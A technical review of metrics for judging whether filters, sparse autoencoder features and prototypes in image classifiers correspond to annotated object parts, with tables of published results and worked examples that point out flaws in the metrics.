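More keypoints do not always help. If two positions are mirror images across the line through two keypoints, each keypoint is equally far from both positions. For example, when a dog in the Animal-Part dataset faces the camera, its left and right ears can be equally far from the centre of the head, and also from a point midway between the front legs. A filter that alternates between the ears then looks perfectly stable. The same problem occurs with three keypoints in a line. The head, back and tail of a flying bird seen from above lie roughly in a line, so a filter can switch between the left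 and right wings without a penalty. Reporting D_k separately for each keypoint helps in the first example but not in these two, which require a keypoint off the line.

The metric can also give a good filter a poor score. Suppose a filter always peaks exactly on a bird's tail. The tail is 150 pixels from the head when the bird stands in profile and 60 pixels away when it faces the camera. If the two poses are equally common, the standard deviation is 45 pixels, or 0.14 after normalisation. The journal version gives an extreme case, in which a snake's head and tail cannot serve as landmarks because the distance between them changes as the snake moves. A researcher can measure how much instability comes from pose by replacing the filter's peak with the tail keypoint and repeating the calculation. The result is the score that a perfect tail filter would get.

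After comparing the two metrics, Zhang and colleagues conclude that how to evaluate a filter's interpretability is still an open problem.

### Results for interpretable CNNs

Zhang and colleagues used both metrics to test networks that they had trained to have one part per filter. The training compares each feature map with a set of templates. For an n-by-n feature map, there is one template for each possible position of the peak and a negative one for images without the part. At a cell s steps from the peak, counting horizontal and vertical steps, a template has the value

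τ·max(1 − β·s/n, −1),

where τ and β are constants. The value is highest at the peak and becomes negative further away. The filter loss, an extra term in the training objective, is the negative of the mutual information between feature maps and templates, so it is low when each feature map clearly fits one template. The network also has a mask layer. It multiplies each feature map by the template centred on the map's highest value and sets negative results to zero, which removes activations far from the peak.

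The table shows results for networks trained to recognise a single kind of animal. The part interpretability scores are for PASCAL-Part, and the instability scores are for the Animal-Part dataset. The "extra layer" column comes from the journal version.

| Network | Part interpretability, ordinary | Part interpretability, interpretable | Instability, ordinary | Instability, ordinary with extra layer | Instability, interpretable |
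|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 0.146 | 0.136 | 0.091 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 0.147 | 0.130 | 0.090 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.145 | 0.126 | 0.090 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 0.144 | 0.121 | 0.085 |

These results are mainly of historical interest, because all four designs are more than ten years old. Zhang and colleagues left out residual networks because the skip connections in these networks carry activations past some layers, so a single feature map can contain patterns from several filters. Vision transformers have skip connections too, so the results may not apply to them.

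For VGG-16, the share of images in which an average filter matched its best part rose from 0.495 to 0.770. Instability fell from 0.144 to 0.085, or from about 46 pixels to 27 on a 224-pixel-wide image. The interpretable networks had one more convolutional layer than the originals, so the journal version added an ordinary layer to the originals for a fairer comparison. That layer alone reduced VGG-16's instability to 0.121, which accounts for 39% of the total reduction. The extra layer accounts for 18% to 35% of the reduction in the other three networks, and for 40% to 66% on CUB, depending on the network.

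Part interpretability has no such control, so the extra layer's contribution to the rise to 0.770 is unknown. The mask layer also complicates the comparison, because Zhang and colleagues computed the metric from the masked feature maps. Suppose a test has 100 images and 14-by-14 feature maps, or 19,600 values. The 0.5% threshold keeps 98 of them, about one per image. If an ordinary filter's strongest values come in groups of three neighbouring cells, at most 33 images have a value above the threshold, and the filter cannot match a part in the rest. With β at 4, the mask reduces the cells next to the peak by 29% relative to the peak and removes everything more than three steps away. Fewer of the 98 values then come from the same image, so more images can have a match even though the filter responds to the same things as before. Applying the same mask to the ordinary network's feature maps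 before scoring would show how large this effect is.

The mask does not move a feature map's peak, so it cannot change the location instability of a finished network in this way, but it can still influence what the network learns. The journal version tested this by training networks with the mask layer but without the filter loss. In the top layer, the filter loss contributed almost nothing to stability. On PASCAL-Part, VGG-16 had an instability of 0.094 without the loss and 0.096 with it, and the loss changed the instability of the other three networks by at most 0.002.

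The loss did help in the layer below, where VGG-16's instability on the Animal-Part dataset was 0.142 for the ordinary network, 0.136 with the mask alone and 0.118 with both the mask and the loss. The loss also concentrated the activations. On PASCAL-Part, the share of VGG-16's unmasked activation that lay within the positive area of the template rose from 0.370 to 0.566. A single compact peak makes a feature map easier to read, but the peak can still fall on different parts in different photographs, such as the head in one and a leg in another.

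The interpretable networks were slightly less accurate than the originals at recognising a single animal. On PASCAL-Part, VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.66% to 95.39%, but it rose from 89.71% to 91.60% when the network had to distinguish six animals. The interpretable networks were also more stable in the six-animal test. VGG-16's instability was 0.073, compared with 0.128 for the original, even though the original had an advantage because Zhang and colleagues assigned each of its filters to whichever animal gave the lowest instability.

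### Features of vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional filters in its later layers, but it computes a list of numbers for each image patch. The numbers at one position in the list, taken across all patches, form a coarse map that a researcher can score like a feature map. Because a single position often responds to several unrelated things, recent studies usually score sparse autoencoder features instead.

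A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each patch's list of numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe the calculation. If e is the list for one patch, the autoencoder computes the features z and a reconstruction ê as

z = σ(W₁(e − b) + c) and ê = W₂z + b,

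where W₁, W₂, b and c contain learned values and σ is a non-linear function. The training keeps ê close to e while most entries of z stay at zero. There are usually more features than numbers in e, in the hope that each will stand for one thing.

The many zeros cause a problem for the 0.5% threshold. If a feature is active on only 0.1% of patches, the threshold is zero. The rule in *Network Dissection* marks pixels at or above the threshold, so it would mark every pixel in every image. Marking only values above zero avoids this.

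*ConceptScope* (2025) rescales each feature's activations to between 0 and 1, segments the image by thresholding them at a range of values, and computes the area under the precision–recall curve. The test used 2,000 ADE20K validation images and masks of 150 categories, such as people, animals and buildings, rather than parts. Accuracy dropped for small objects because the activations have a resolution of only 16 by 16, and most parts are even smaller than those objects. However, the metric suits small regions better than ROC area does. In the earlier example of a heatmap that marks a whole bird evenly, the ROC area for the head was 0.90, but the area under the precision–recall curve would be only 0.05.

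*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) tests learned features against PartImageNet's part masks. It compares three kinds of sparse autoencoder, trained on patches from the vision transformer DINOv2, with its own method, also called DisParQ, which assigns each patch to exactly one learned concept. Each method could use at most 16 features or concepts per image. Mean IoU measures the part segmentation produced by labelling each feature with its dominant part. Locality measures whether a feature covers one part, and consistency measures whether it covers the same part in every image. All scores in the table are percentages.

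| Method | Dictionary size | Mean IoU | Locality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 2,048 | 24.8 | 20.6 | 9.8 |
| PatchSAE | 49,152 | 25.0 | 24.7 | 4.4 |
| MSAE | 8,192 | 20.5 | 18.0 | 8.1 |
| DisParQ | 1,024 | 35.9 | 36.4 | 16.3 |

Of the three autoencoders, PatchSAE has the highest mean IoU but the lowest consistency, possibly because of the size of its dictionary. If 100 features each mark the head in a different 1% of photographs, all are named "head" and together they outline the head in every photograph, but none represents heads in general. Mean IoU after naming therefore shows whether a dictionary as a whole covers the parts. A study has to report consistency to support the claim that one feature represents one part.

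The best consistency in the table is only 16.3%. A ranking by one of these metrics may not hold for another. For example, PDiscoFormer, which is trained with class labels and was included by Pardyl and colleagues for reference, scored 2.0% on consistency. But on CUB, its parts predicted the keypoints' positions far better than DisParQ's concepts did, with a normalised error of 2.87 against 9.36.

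Metrics that don't use annotations are a poor substitute for those that do. Chiaburu and colleagues scored sparse autoencoders with several common metrics of this kind, such as reconstruction error and the similarity between dictionary entries. They also adapted a test used on language models. In their version, a captioning model describes each image patch, a language model uses the captions to guess what makes a feature active, and the score is how well that guess predicts the feature's activations on other images. The common metrics did not correlate with one another or with this test. Chiaburu and colleagues take this as support for evaluating explanations against ground truth, and mention a 2026 study by Klotz and colleagues that does so with annotated concepts from CUB and COCO.

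Some methods name units without using location. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) labels the neurons of vision transformers with CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. The method records a neuron's activation on each image and picks the word whose CLIP scores follow the most similar pattern across the images. It can use any word as a label and needs no masks. But if a neuron responds to feathers, the same photographs will also match "beak", so the method could choose that label, and only a comparison with part masks can show that the neuron is not active on the beak.

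As in the later layers of a convolutional network, a feature that is always active on the beak may carry information from elsewhere in the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports that some features are not confined to one area of the image, and that looking at the patches where they are most active can fail to explain them. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) studies models that find parts of a bird and predict its attributes from them. When the models used part features computed after the patches had exchanged information, they predicted attributes from masks that covered only some of the relevant part. When a second stage received only the pixels inside the mask, the masks expanded and matched the annotated parts much more closely. Masking the input also works as a test for a single feature. If a "beak"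 feature stops activating when everything except the beak is blanked out, it depended on something outside the beak, however high its IoU.

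## Scoring prototypes against part keypoints

Unlike a filter, which may or may not represent a part, a part-prototype network is meant to use parts. ProtoPNet, the bird classifier from *This Looks Like That*, explains a prediction by showing which regions of the photograph resemble its learned patches, called prototypes. With the usual starting weights, each prototype's best match raises the score of its own species (weight 1) and lowers the scores of the other 199 species (weight −0.5).

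Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet with species labels only. One term in the training objective pulls at least one cell of each training image towards a prototype of the right species, and another pushes the cells away from prototypes of the wrong species. Neither term depends on which part a cell shows, so a prototype can match the beak in one photograph and a foot in the next, as long as every photograph of the species contains something close to it. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with clip-art pictures in which children are happy if there is a sun or a dog. A network could classify these pictures correctly with a single prototype that matches both suns and dogs, although they look different.

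Researchers can use CUB's 15 keypoints to check whether a prototype stays on one part. Prototype scores are based on which keypoints lie close to the match, whereas location instability measures how much a peak's distance from fixed keypoints varies.

### Consistency, stability and purity

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, introduced two scores. The consistency score measures whether prototypes land on the same part in different images:

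1. Enlarge the prototype's grid of similarities to the size of the image and find the highest value.
2. Draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels centred on that point.
3. List the parts whose keypoints are inside the box.
4. Repeat this for all test images of the prototype's species, usually about 30. For each part, divide the number of images in which it is inside the box by the number in which it is visible.
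5. Call the prototype consistent if the highest of these shares is at least 0.8.

The network's consistency score is the percentage of its prototypes that are consistent.

The stability score measures whether a prototype stays on the same parts when the image changes slightly. Huang and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each image and draw the box again. A prototype's stability is the share of images in which the list of parts stays exactly the same, and the network's score is the average over its prototypes.

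Nauta and colleagues define purity, which uses a smaller region and fewer images. For each prototype, they take the ten images with the highest similarity and mark a 32-by-32-pixel patch where the prototype matches each image. Purity is the share of the ten patches that contain the same part's keypoint, and the network's score is the average purity of the prototypes it uses. They merge the left and right versions of a part, since the difference does not matter here, and use whichever keypoint is nearer to the patch.

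### One prototype in ten photographs

Suppose a prototype for Brewer's sparrow comes from a training patch that shows a beak. The table shows the prototype's results on ten test photographs of the species and, for brevity, includes only the beak, forehead, crown and tail. The last column assumes that these photographs are also the prototype's ten strongest matches.

| Photograph | Hidden parts | In the 72-pixel box | In the box after noise | In the 32-pixel patch |
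|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | beak, forehead | beak, forehead | beak |
| 2 | none | beak, forehead | beak, forehead | beak |
| 3 | none | beak, forehead, crown | beak, forehead | beak |
| 4 | none | beak, forehead | beak, forehead | beak |
| 5 | none | beak | beak | beak |
| 6 | none | beak, forehead | beak, forehead | forehead |
| 7 | none | beak, forehead, crown | beak, forehead, crown | beak |
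| 8 | none | tail | beak, forehead | tail |
| 9 | beak, forehead | crown | crown | crown |
| 10 | beak | forehead, crown | crown | forehead |

The beak is visible in eight photographs and inside the box in seven of them, which gives a share of 7/8, or 0.88. The forehead's share is 7/9, the crown's 4/10 and the tail's 1/10. The highest share exceeds 0.8, so the prototype is consistent. If the calculation divided by all ten photographs, the beak's share would be 0.70 and the prototype would fail because of two photographs that show no beak.

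Adding noise leaves the list of parts unchanged in seven of the ten photographs, so the prototype's stability is 0.70. Photograph 3 counts as a failure because the box no longer contains the crown, even though it still contains the beak. Photograph 8 also counts as a failure, although the noise moved the box from the tail to the beak.

The patch contains the beak in six of the ten photographs, so the purity is 0.60. Leaving out the two photographs with a hidden beak would raise it to 6/8, or 0.75, but the published definition of purity includes them.

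As with part interpretability, a part visible in only a few photographs can inflate the consistency score, so a test should require each part to be visible in a minimum number of photographs. The stability score can also be misleading, because a prototype that always matches the sky has an empty list of parts both before and after the noise and therefore counts as perfectly stable.

### Scores for ProtoPNet and its successors

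Huang and colleagues applied their scores to ProtoPNet and four later networks. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. ProtoPool lets species share prototypes. Deformable ProtoPNet builds each prototype from several pieces that can move relative to one another. TesNet measures similarity differently and adds training terms that keep prototypes distinct.

Huang and colleagues also tested their own network, in which a prototype counts only towards its own species and an extra training term makes the deep feature maps keep the spatial layout of the shallow ones. They tried each design with five backbones, the convolutional networks that supply the grid of features. All values in the table are percentages, and ranges cover the five backbones. The purity scores and the accuracy of PIP-Net come from Nauta and colleagues.

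| Network | Consistency | Stability | Purity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 19.8–28.9 | 14 | 68.7–73.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 | 46 | 78.0–80.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 | 36 | 78.4–82.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4 | 53.5–64.7 | – | 77.9–83.3 |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1 | 58.2–67.5 | – | 81.4–84.8 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 | – | 82.5–86.5 |
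| PIP-Net, ResNet backbone | – | – | 65 | 82.0 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt backbone | – | – | 93 | 84.3 |

More than two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes failed the consistency test on every backbone. ProtoPNet did no better with vision transformers, where its consistency was between 12.3% and 27.3%. The few example pictures usually shown with such networks therefore give a misleading impression of the typical prototype.

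Consistency and purity can rank networks differently. ProtoPool is more consistent than ProtoPNet on all five backbones but has lower purity. One likely reason is that its prototypes serve several species. Huang and colleagues test each ProtoPool prototype only on the species to which it is most strongly assigned, whereas the ten strongest matches used for purity can come from any species. The two scores also summarise prototypes differently. If every prototype's best share were 0.75, the consistency score would be 0%, whereas averaging the shares would give 75%.

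PIP-Net uses each feature map as a prototype instead of storing patches. A softmax makes the values in each cell add up to 1 and pushes every cell towards a single prototype. During training, the network sees two altered versions of the same photograph and learns to assign the same prototype to the same place in both. This directly discourages a prototype from representing unrelated things, such as suns and dogs.

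Some of PIP-Net's lead comes from other sources, though. The older networks in the purity comparison used ResNet backbones, so the fair comparison is between the 65% for PIP-Net with a ResNet and ProtoPNet's 46%. PIP-Net with ConvNeXt reached 60% before any training on species labels. PIP-Net also uses a grid of 28 by 28 or 26 by 26 cells instead of 7 by 7. Its patches overlap, so one can usually be centred close to a part.

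A prototype with low purity can still be meaningful. Nauta and colleagues point out that some prototypes may represent a colour or something that is not a bird part, such as leaves. They also report a purity of 92% on PartImageNet, where a patch only has to overlap the part's mask. This is an easier test than hitting one of 15 keypoints, because PartImageNet has at most five parts per object.

Huang and colleagues also tried a stricter version of stability, which requires the boxes before and after noise to have an IoU of at least 0.8. A 72-pixel box can move sideways by at most 8 pixels and still pass. With the ResNet-34 backbone, ProtoPNet's stability fell from 53.8% to 35.1%, while their own network's fell only from 72.1% to 70.4%. In at least 18.7% of ProtoPNet's cases, the box moved noticeably while the list of parts stayed the same. Some of these boxes may have moved from one area of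 background to another.

### The match may come from outside the patch

All three scores assume that whatever lies inside the box or patch produced the match. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues dispute this in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023). They calculated that in most of the backbones used for these networks, the theoretical receptive field of a cell is the entire image. The smallest average they found was about 70% of the image, for VGG-19. A prototype that appears to match a beak may therefore also be responding to the rest of the bird and the branch it is sitting on.

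This argument does not show how large the problem is, because pixels near the edge of a theoretical receptive field usually have little influence. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each CUB test image, they took the prototype with the strongest match and drew the smallest box around the top 10% of its enlarged similarity map. They then changed only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps chosen to weaken the match as much as possible. If the match depended only on the pixels inside the box, these changes would not affect it.

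The location change is 1 minus the IoU of the boxes before and after the modification. The drop in similarity is relative to the original value. The table gives percentages for a ResNet-34 backbone, and its last two columns show the results after training designed to reduce the problem.

| Network | Location change | Drop in similarity | Accuracy before and after modification | Location change, new training | Drop in similarity, new training |
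|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 76.4, 68.2 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 81.6, 75.8 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 80.8, 76.0 | 30.0 | 8.4 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 82.5, 70.4 | 20.7 | 1.7 |

Changing pixels outside the box could thus lower the similarity that ProtoPNet reported for its best match by almost a quarter. With a VGG-16 backbone, the drop was only 7.0%, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to its narrower receptive field. ProtoPool had the largest location change, although it is about twice as consistent as ProtoPNet on the same ResNet-34 backbone, so a prototype can land on the same part in every photograph and still depend on the pixels around that part.

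The modifications are a worst case, so they show that the surroundings can change a match, but not how much the surroundings contributed to it in the original photograph. The drop in similarity is also hard to compare between networks, because they measure similarity differently. Sacha and colleagues found that TesNet did about equally well without its special training terms, and they think its similarity function explains most of its advantage. Location change depends less on the scale of the similarities, so it is probably a better basis for comparing networks.

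The new training adds an extra pass through the network with everything outside the highlighted region blanked out, and penalises any change in the similarity map. It also covers random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise. The rectangles alone reduced ProtoPNet's drop in similarity from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised its accuracy from 76.4% to 78.6%. Misalignment is therefore not inherent to prototype networks, although the training barely helped ProtoPool.

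### Limiting what a cell can see

Carmichael and colleagues changed the network instead. Their PixPNet takes its features from an earlier layer, where each cell depends on a smaller area of the image. It also calculates exactly which pixels can affect each cell and assigns the cell's similarity to those pixels, replacing the usual method of enlarging the similarity grid.

To compare the two ways of locating a match, they started with an image of random pixels and restored the photograph's pixels in the order given by each map. With a better map, the original similarity returns sooner. In a version of PixPNet based on VGG-13, where each cell depends on 9.7% of the image on average, similarity recovered after 13.0% of the pixels were restored using the new map and 84.1% using the enlarged grid.

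The choice of map also changes the consistency score of an otherwise identical network:

| Backbone and layer | Image area per cell | Accuracy | Consistency, enlarged grid | Consistency, receptive fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 48.1% | 66.9% |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 44.1% | 69.5% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 45.8% | 47.6% |
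| ResNet-50, third stage | 69.8% | 76.6% | 53.5% | 47.9% |

For VGG-16, moving the box raised the consistency score by 25 points without changing the network. A low score can therefore reflect a poor method of locating the match rather than a poor prototype. The ResNet-50 result shows that the new map is not always better.

PixPNet seems to trade some accuracy for interpretability in the results Carmichael and colleagues report, although they say it improves interpretability without sacrificing accuracy. The VGG-13 version comes closest to using parts, but it is 4.5 points less accurate than the VGG-16 version. Each cell in the VGG-16 version depends on about half of the image, an area much larger than a part such as a beak, even if the explanation reports that area accurately.

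Carmichael and colleagues kept the 72-pixel box for measuring consistency so that their scores could be compared with earlier ones. They call this fixed size a notable weakness because it ignores the network's design. In an image 224 pixels wide, the box covers about 10% of the area. That closely matches the receptive field of a cell in the VGG-13 version, but is only a fifth of the receptive field in the VGG-16 version, which has the highest score in the table.

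### Box size, neighbouring parts and cropping

The 72-pixel box has five times the area of the 32-pixel patch used for purity, so it often contains several parts. CUB has separate keypoints for a bird's beak, forehead, crown, nape, throat and eyes, all on or near the head. A box centred on the crown may include most of them.

Suppose a bird's beak and nape are 60 pixels apart, with the crown halfway between them. A prototype matches the beak in half the photographs and the nape in the other half. The box extends 36 pixels to each side of the match, so it always contains the crown. The crown's share is therefore 1, and the prototype counts as consistent even though it never matches the crown. The 32-pixel patch extends only 16 pixels to each side, so it misses the crown and contains the beak in only half the photographs, which gives a purity of 0.5.

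A consistency score from the 72-pixel box can support the claim that a prototype finds the head, but usually not that it finds the crown. Huang and colleagues report results for a single box size. Repeating the calculation with boxes of 32, 48 and 72 pixels would show how precisely the prototypes locate parts. Another option is to merge the neighbouring keypoints into a "head" label, so that the label is no more specific than the box allows.

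Cropping changes how much of the bird the box covers. Huang and colleagues crop every photograph to the bird, while Carmichael and colleagues use whole photographs. If the bird is half as wide and half as tall as the photograph, cropping doubles its width and height in the network's input. Without cropping, the keypoints are half as far apart, so more of them fit in the same box, which makes consistency easier to achieve. However, an uncropped photograph also has more background for a prototype to match by mistake. Because these two effects work in opposite directions, PixPNet's scores cannot be compared directly with those in the earlier table. Setting the box's width to a fixed fraction of the bird's width would remove the first effect.

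### Results since 2024

*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) uses Huang and colleagues' scores. It reports consistency 3.8 to 9.4 points higher than that of earlier networks on four backbones, and stability 11 to 23.7 points higher on three of those backbones and one other.

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, retrained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with the same ResNet-50 backbone and the same 7-by-7 grid, which removed PIP-Net's advantage of a finer grid. PIP-Net was still the most accurate on CUB (74.0%, against 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool), and its matches moved least when the images were slightly altered. However, its highlighted regions included more background than ProtoPNet's.

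Schlinge and colleagues also tested the pruning step that Chen and colleagues proposed for removing background prototypes. Pruning reduced the prototypes from 2,000 to about 1,892, but the remaining ones covered about as much background as before.

Their consistency score measures something different from the earlier score of the same name. It records how often each part falls inside the highlighted box and averages the values over all parts, whereas Huang and colleagues take the highest value. If each value is a share of images, a prototype that always marks only the beak scores 1/15, while one that always marks the whole bird can score 1. A high score therefore indicates that a prototype covers many parts, not that it consistently marks one.

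People may not understand every prototype, even when purity is high. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes that mix several concepts, and proposes a method for splitting them. Purity can miss such mixtures because, like location instability, it uses only the strongest matches.

*OPAL* (2026) reports a consistency of 50.5% and a stability of 75.9% on CUB, both the second-best among the networks it compares. Huang and colleagues had reported a higher consistency for their own network, 56.5% to 72.0%, so OPAL's rank depends on which networks and backbones a comparison includes.

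Huang and colleagues found that these scores generally rise with accuracy, both between networks and during training. In *OPAL*, however, removing two components, a softmax across channels and global max pooling, reduced accuracy only slightly but made consistency and stability markedly worse. Accuracy is therefore not a reliable substitute for checking where the prototypes land.

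## Error and fitness of estimated part contributions

Some explanations estimate how much each part contributed to the network's score, such as 30% from the head. A keypoint or mask cannot confirm this estimate because it marks only where the head is. Researchers therefore compare the estimate with measurements on the network. Part annotations play a smaller role here than in the earlier scores, because they only help decide which filters count as head filters.

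The main example is the decision-tree method in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (Zhang et al., 2018, revised 2019). It explains networks trained with the filter loss, so each filter in the top convolutional layer should respond to a single part.

### From filters to a percentage

In these networks, only fully connected layers and ReLUs come after the top convolutional layer. Together they form a piecewise linear function, so for any one image the score equals a weighted sum of that convolutional layer's activations plus a constant. Each weight is the gradient of the score with respect to one activation, and that activation's contribution is the gradient times the activation.

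Suppose a network has five filters and gives these values for one photograph of a dog:

| Filter | Part | Activation | Gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | head | 5 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 2 | head | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | torso | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 4 | torso | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | legs | 5 | −0.2 | −1 |

Adding the contributions of each part's filters gives 3 for the head, 6 for the torso and −1 for the legs. These add up to 8, so if the constant is 4, the score is 12.

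Zhang and colleagues convert part contributions to percentages by dividing the absolute value of each contribution by the sum of the absolute values. Suppose a score of 12 is made up of 3 points from the head, 6 from the torso, −1 from the legs and a constant of 4. The absolute values of the part contributions sum to 10, so the head gets 30%, the torso 60% and the legs 10%. These percentages are not shares of the score. The head's 3 points are only 25% of the score, and the legs get 10% although they lowered it. The percentages also omit the constant, which supplied a third of the score. An explanation should therefore also give the signed contributions and the constant.

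A real filter has a value in every cell of its feature map. Zhang and colleagues simplify the calculation by summing the activations and multiplying the total by the average gradient. This works if the gradient is about the same in every cell. But suppose a map has four cells, one with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.4, and three where both are 0. The true value is 4, but the shortcut gives 10 × 0.1 = 1. Zhang and colleagues justify the shortcut by noting that each filter has a single activation peak, but that does not make the gradients equal. Multiplying cell by cell before adding avoids the problem and takes almost no extra computation.

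### What the tree adds

Each image has its own gradients and therefore its own explanation. The decision tree summarises these explanations for a whole category. It starts with one leaf for each training image of the category, which stores that image's gradients, and the algorithm then repeatedly merges two nodes into one. Each merged node has one set of weights, which follows the average direction of its images' gradients and leaves out filters that matter little. Merging stops when it no longer improves an objective that rewards distinguishing the category from other images and penalises a large number of nodes.

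For VGG-16, the second layer of the finished tree had four or five nodes on average, while the 100th layer had between 360 and 430. One node might cover standing birds and give large weights to head filters, and another might cover flying birds and give large weights to wing filters.

To explain a prediction, the method moves down the tree from the root. At each step, it picks the node whose weights point in the direction most similar to the image's own gradients. It then multiplies that node's weights by the image's activations to estimate the contributions. The image's gradients are enough to explain a single prediction, but the tree is useful as a short description of how the network recognises a category. The two metrics below measure how much accuracy that description loses.

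### Assigning filters to parts

Each filter belongs to exactly one part. Zhang and colleagues made the assignment differently for each dataset:

- For the ILSVRC 2013 DET Animal-Part dataset, they labelled the filters by hand.
- For PASCAL-Part, they estimated the image regions that activated each filter and chose the nearest of a few major parts across all images of the animal.
- For CUB-200-2011, they treated all 200 species as one category, "bird", and gave each filter to the nearest of four keypoints: breast, forehead, nape and tail.

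The CUB part list has no category for wings, feet or "none of these". A filter that responds to feet must still be assigned to one of the four listed parts, probably the breast or the tail, and its contribution is counted under that part. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a filter may respond to unrelated things in a few difficult images.

Hand labels can include parts that no dataset annotates. For example, a later study of the same kind of network, *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019), attributes 17.8% of one prediction to the head, 47.4% to the torso and 15.1% to the "joint of head & torso". Counting the joint as part of the head would raise the head's share to 32.9% without any change to the network. A report should therefore state how many filters were assigned to each part and how filters that fall between two parts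 were handled.

### Contribution error

Zhang and colleagues measure a part's true contribution by silencing its filters, which means setting their activations to zero, and recording how far the score drops. The contribution error of part p is

E[estimate_p − drop_p] / E[score],

where E is the average over images. In the dog photograph, the estimate for the head is 3. If silencing filters 1 and 2 lowers the score from 12 to 8, the drop is 4 and the difference is −1. With a mean score of 10, this photograph has an error of −0.1.

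The formula has no absolute value, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. Suppose the estimate for the head is too high by 0.3 of the mean score in one photograph and too low by 0.3 in another. The errors average to zero, as they would if both estimates were perfect, but the average absolute error is 0.3. The signed average can show whether a method systematically gives a part too much or too little credit, but it does not measure accuracy.

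The 2018 and 2019 versions of the study print the same signed formula. All the errors they report are positive, however. Either the tree overestimates every part, or Zhang and colleagues took an absolute value at some point that the formula leaves out. The table shows their results on CUB:

| Tree layer | Breast | Forehead | Nape | Tail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
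| 5th | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| 10th | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 50th | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| 100th | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

The average error falls from 0.013 to 0.009, mostly because the breast's error is smaller, while the tail's hardly changes. Even the roughly five nodes in the second layer have an average error of only 1.3% of the mean score.

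A small error may not mean that a part's contribution was estimated well, because a part that matters little has a small error even if its estimate is zero. Suppose silencing the forehead filters lowers the score by 0.4% on average. A method that always estimated zero for the forehead would have an absolute error of 0.004, the same as the error for the tree's second layer. The tables do not give the drops, so readers cannot tell whether 0.004 is a good result for the forehead. Reporting each part's average drop next to its error would settle this. Another option is to divide the error by the part's own drop, but this gives huge values when the drop is close to zero.

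The method divides each image's gradients and score by the length of its gradient vector, so the measured drop needs the same division to be in comparable units.

### The additive explainer

In the first version of *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018) estimated contributions differently. In an appendix, they call the decision-tree study's assumption that a feature matters in proportion to its gradient "quite problematic", although Quanshi Zhang is an author of both studies. They consider the assumption acceptable for describing a group of images but not for explaining a single one.

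Chen and colleagues train a second network, the explainer, instead of using gradients directly. For each image, the explainer predicts a weight for every filter, and the weighted sum of the filters' activations plus a constant has to reproduce the classifier's score. Many sets of weights can do this because the classifier has 256 or 512 filters in its top layer. Without further guidance, the explainer tends to attribute the score to a few filters, leaving out most of the strongly active ones.

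Chen and colleagues counter this by pulling the weights towards the classifier's gradients early in training. The pull has strength β/√t in training round t, so it gradually fades, but the method still relies on gradients as a starting point. It also rules out negative weights, so an active filter always counts in favour of the animal. Chen and colleagues note that all parts made positive contributions in their examples, but the ban on negative weights made this likely whatever the classifier had learned.

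Their contribution error takes the absolute difference for each image before averaging, so overestimates and underestimates can't cancel. It also rescales the drops so that they add up to the score:

reference_p = score × drop_p / (sum of the drops of all parts).

They computed this error for dogs in PASCAL-Part and compared the explainer with a baseline, the same explainer trained without the pull towards the gradients. The 2018 version gives a mean error of 0.164 for the baseline and 0.089 for the full method, and states that β was 10. The conference version by Chen and colleagues assigns the 0.089 to β = 25 and reports 0.100 for β = 10:

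| Part of the dog | Baseline | β = 10 | β = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.399 | 0.202 | 0.181 |
| Mouth and nose | 0.267 | 0.140 | 0.153 |
| Ear | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| Torso | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.019 |
| Leg | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.053 |
| Average | 0.164 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

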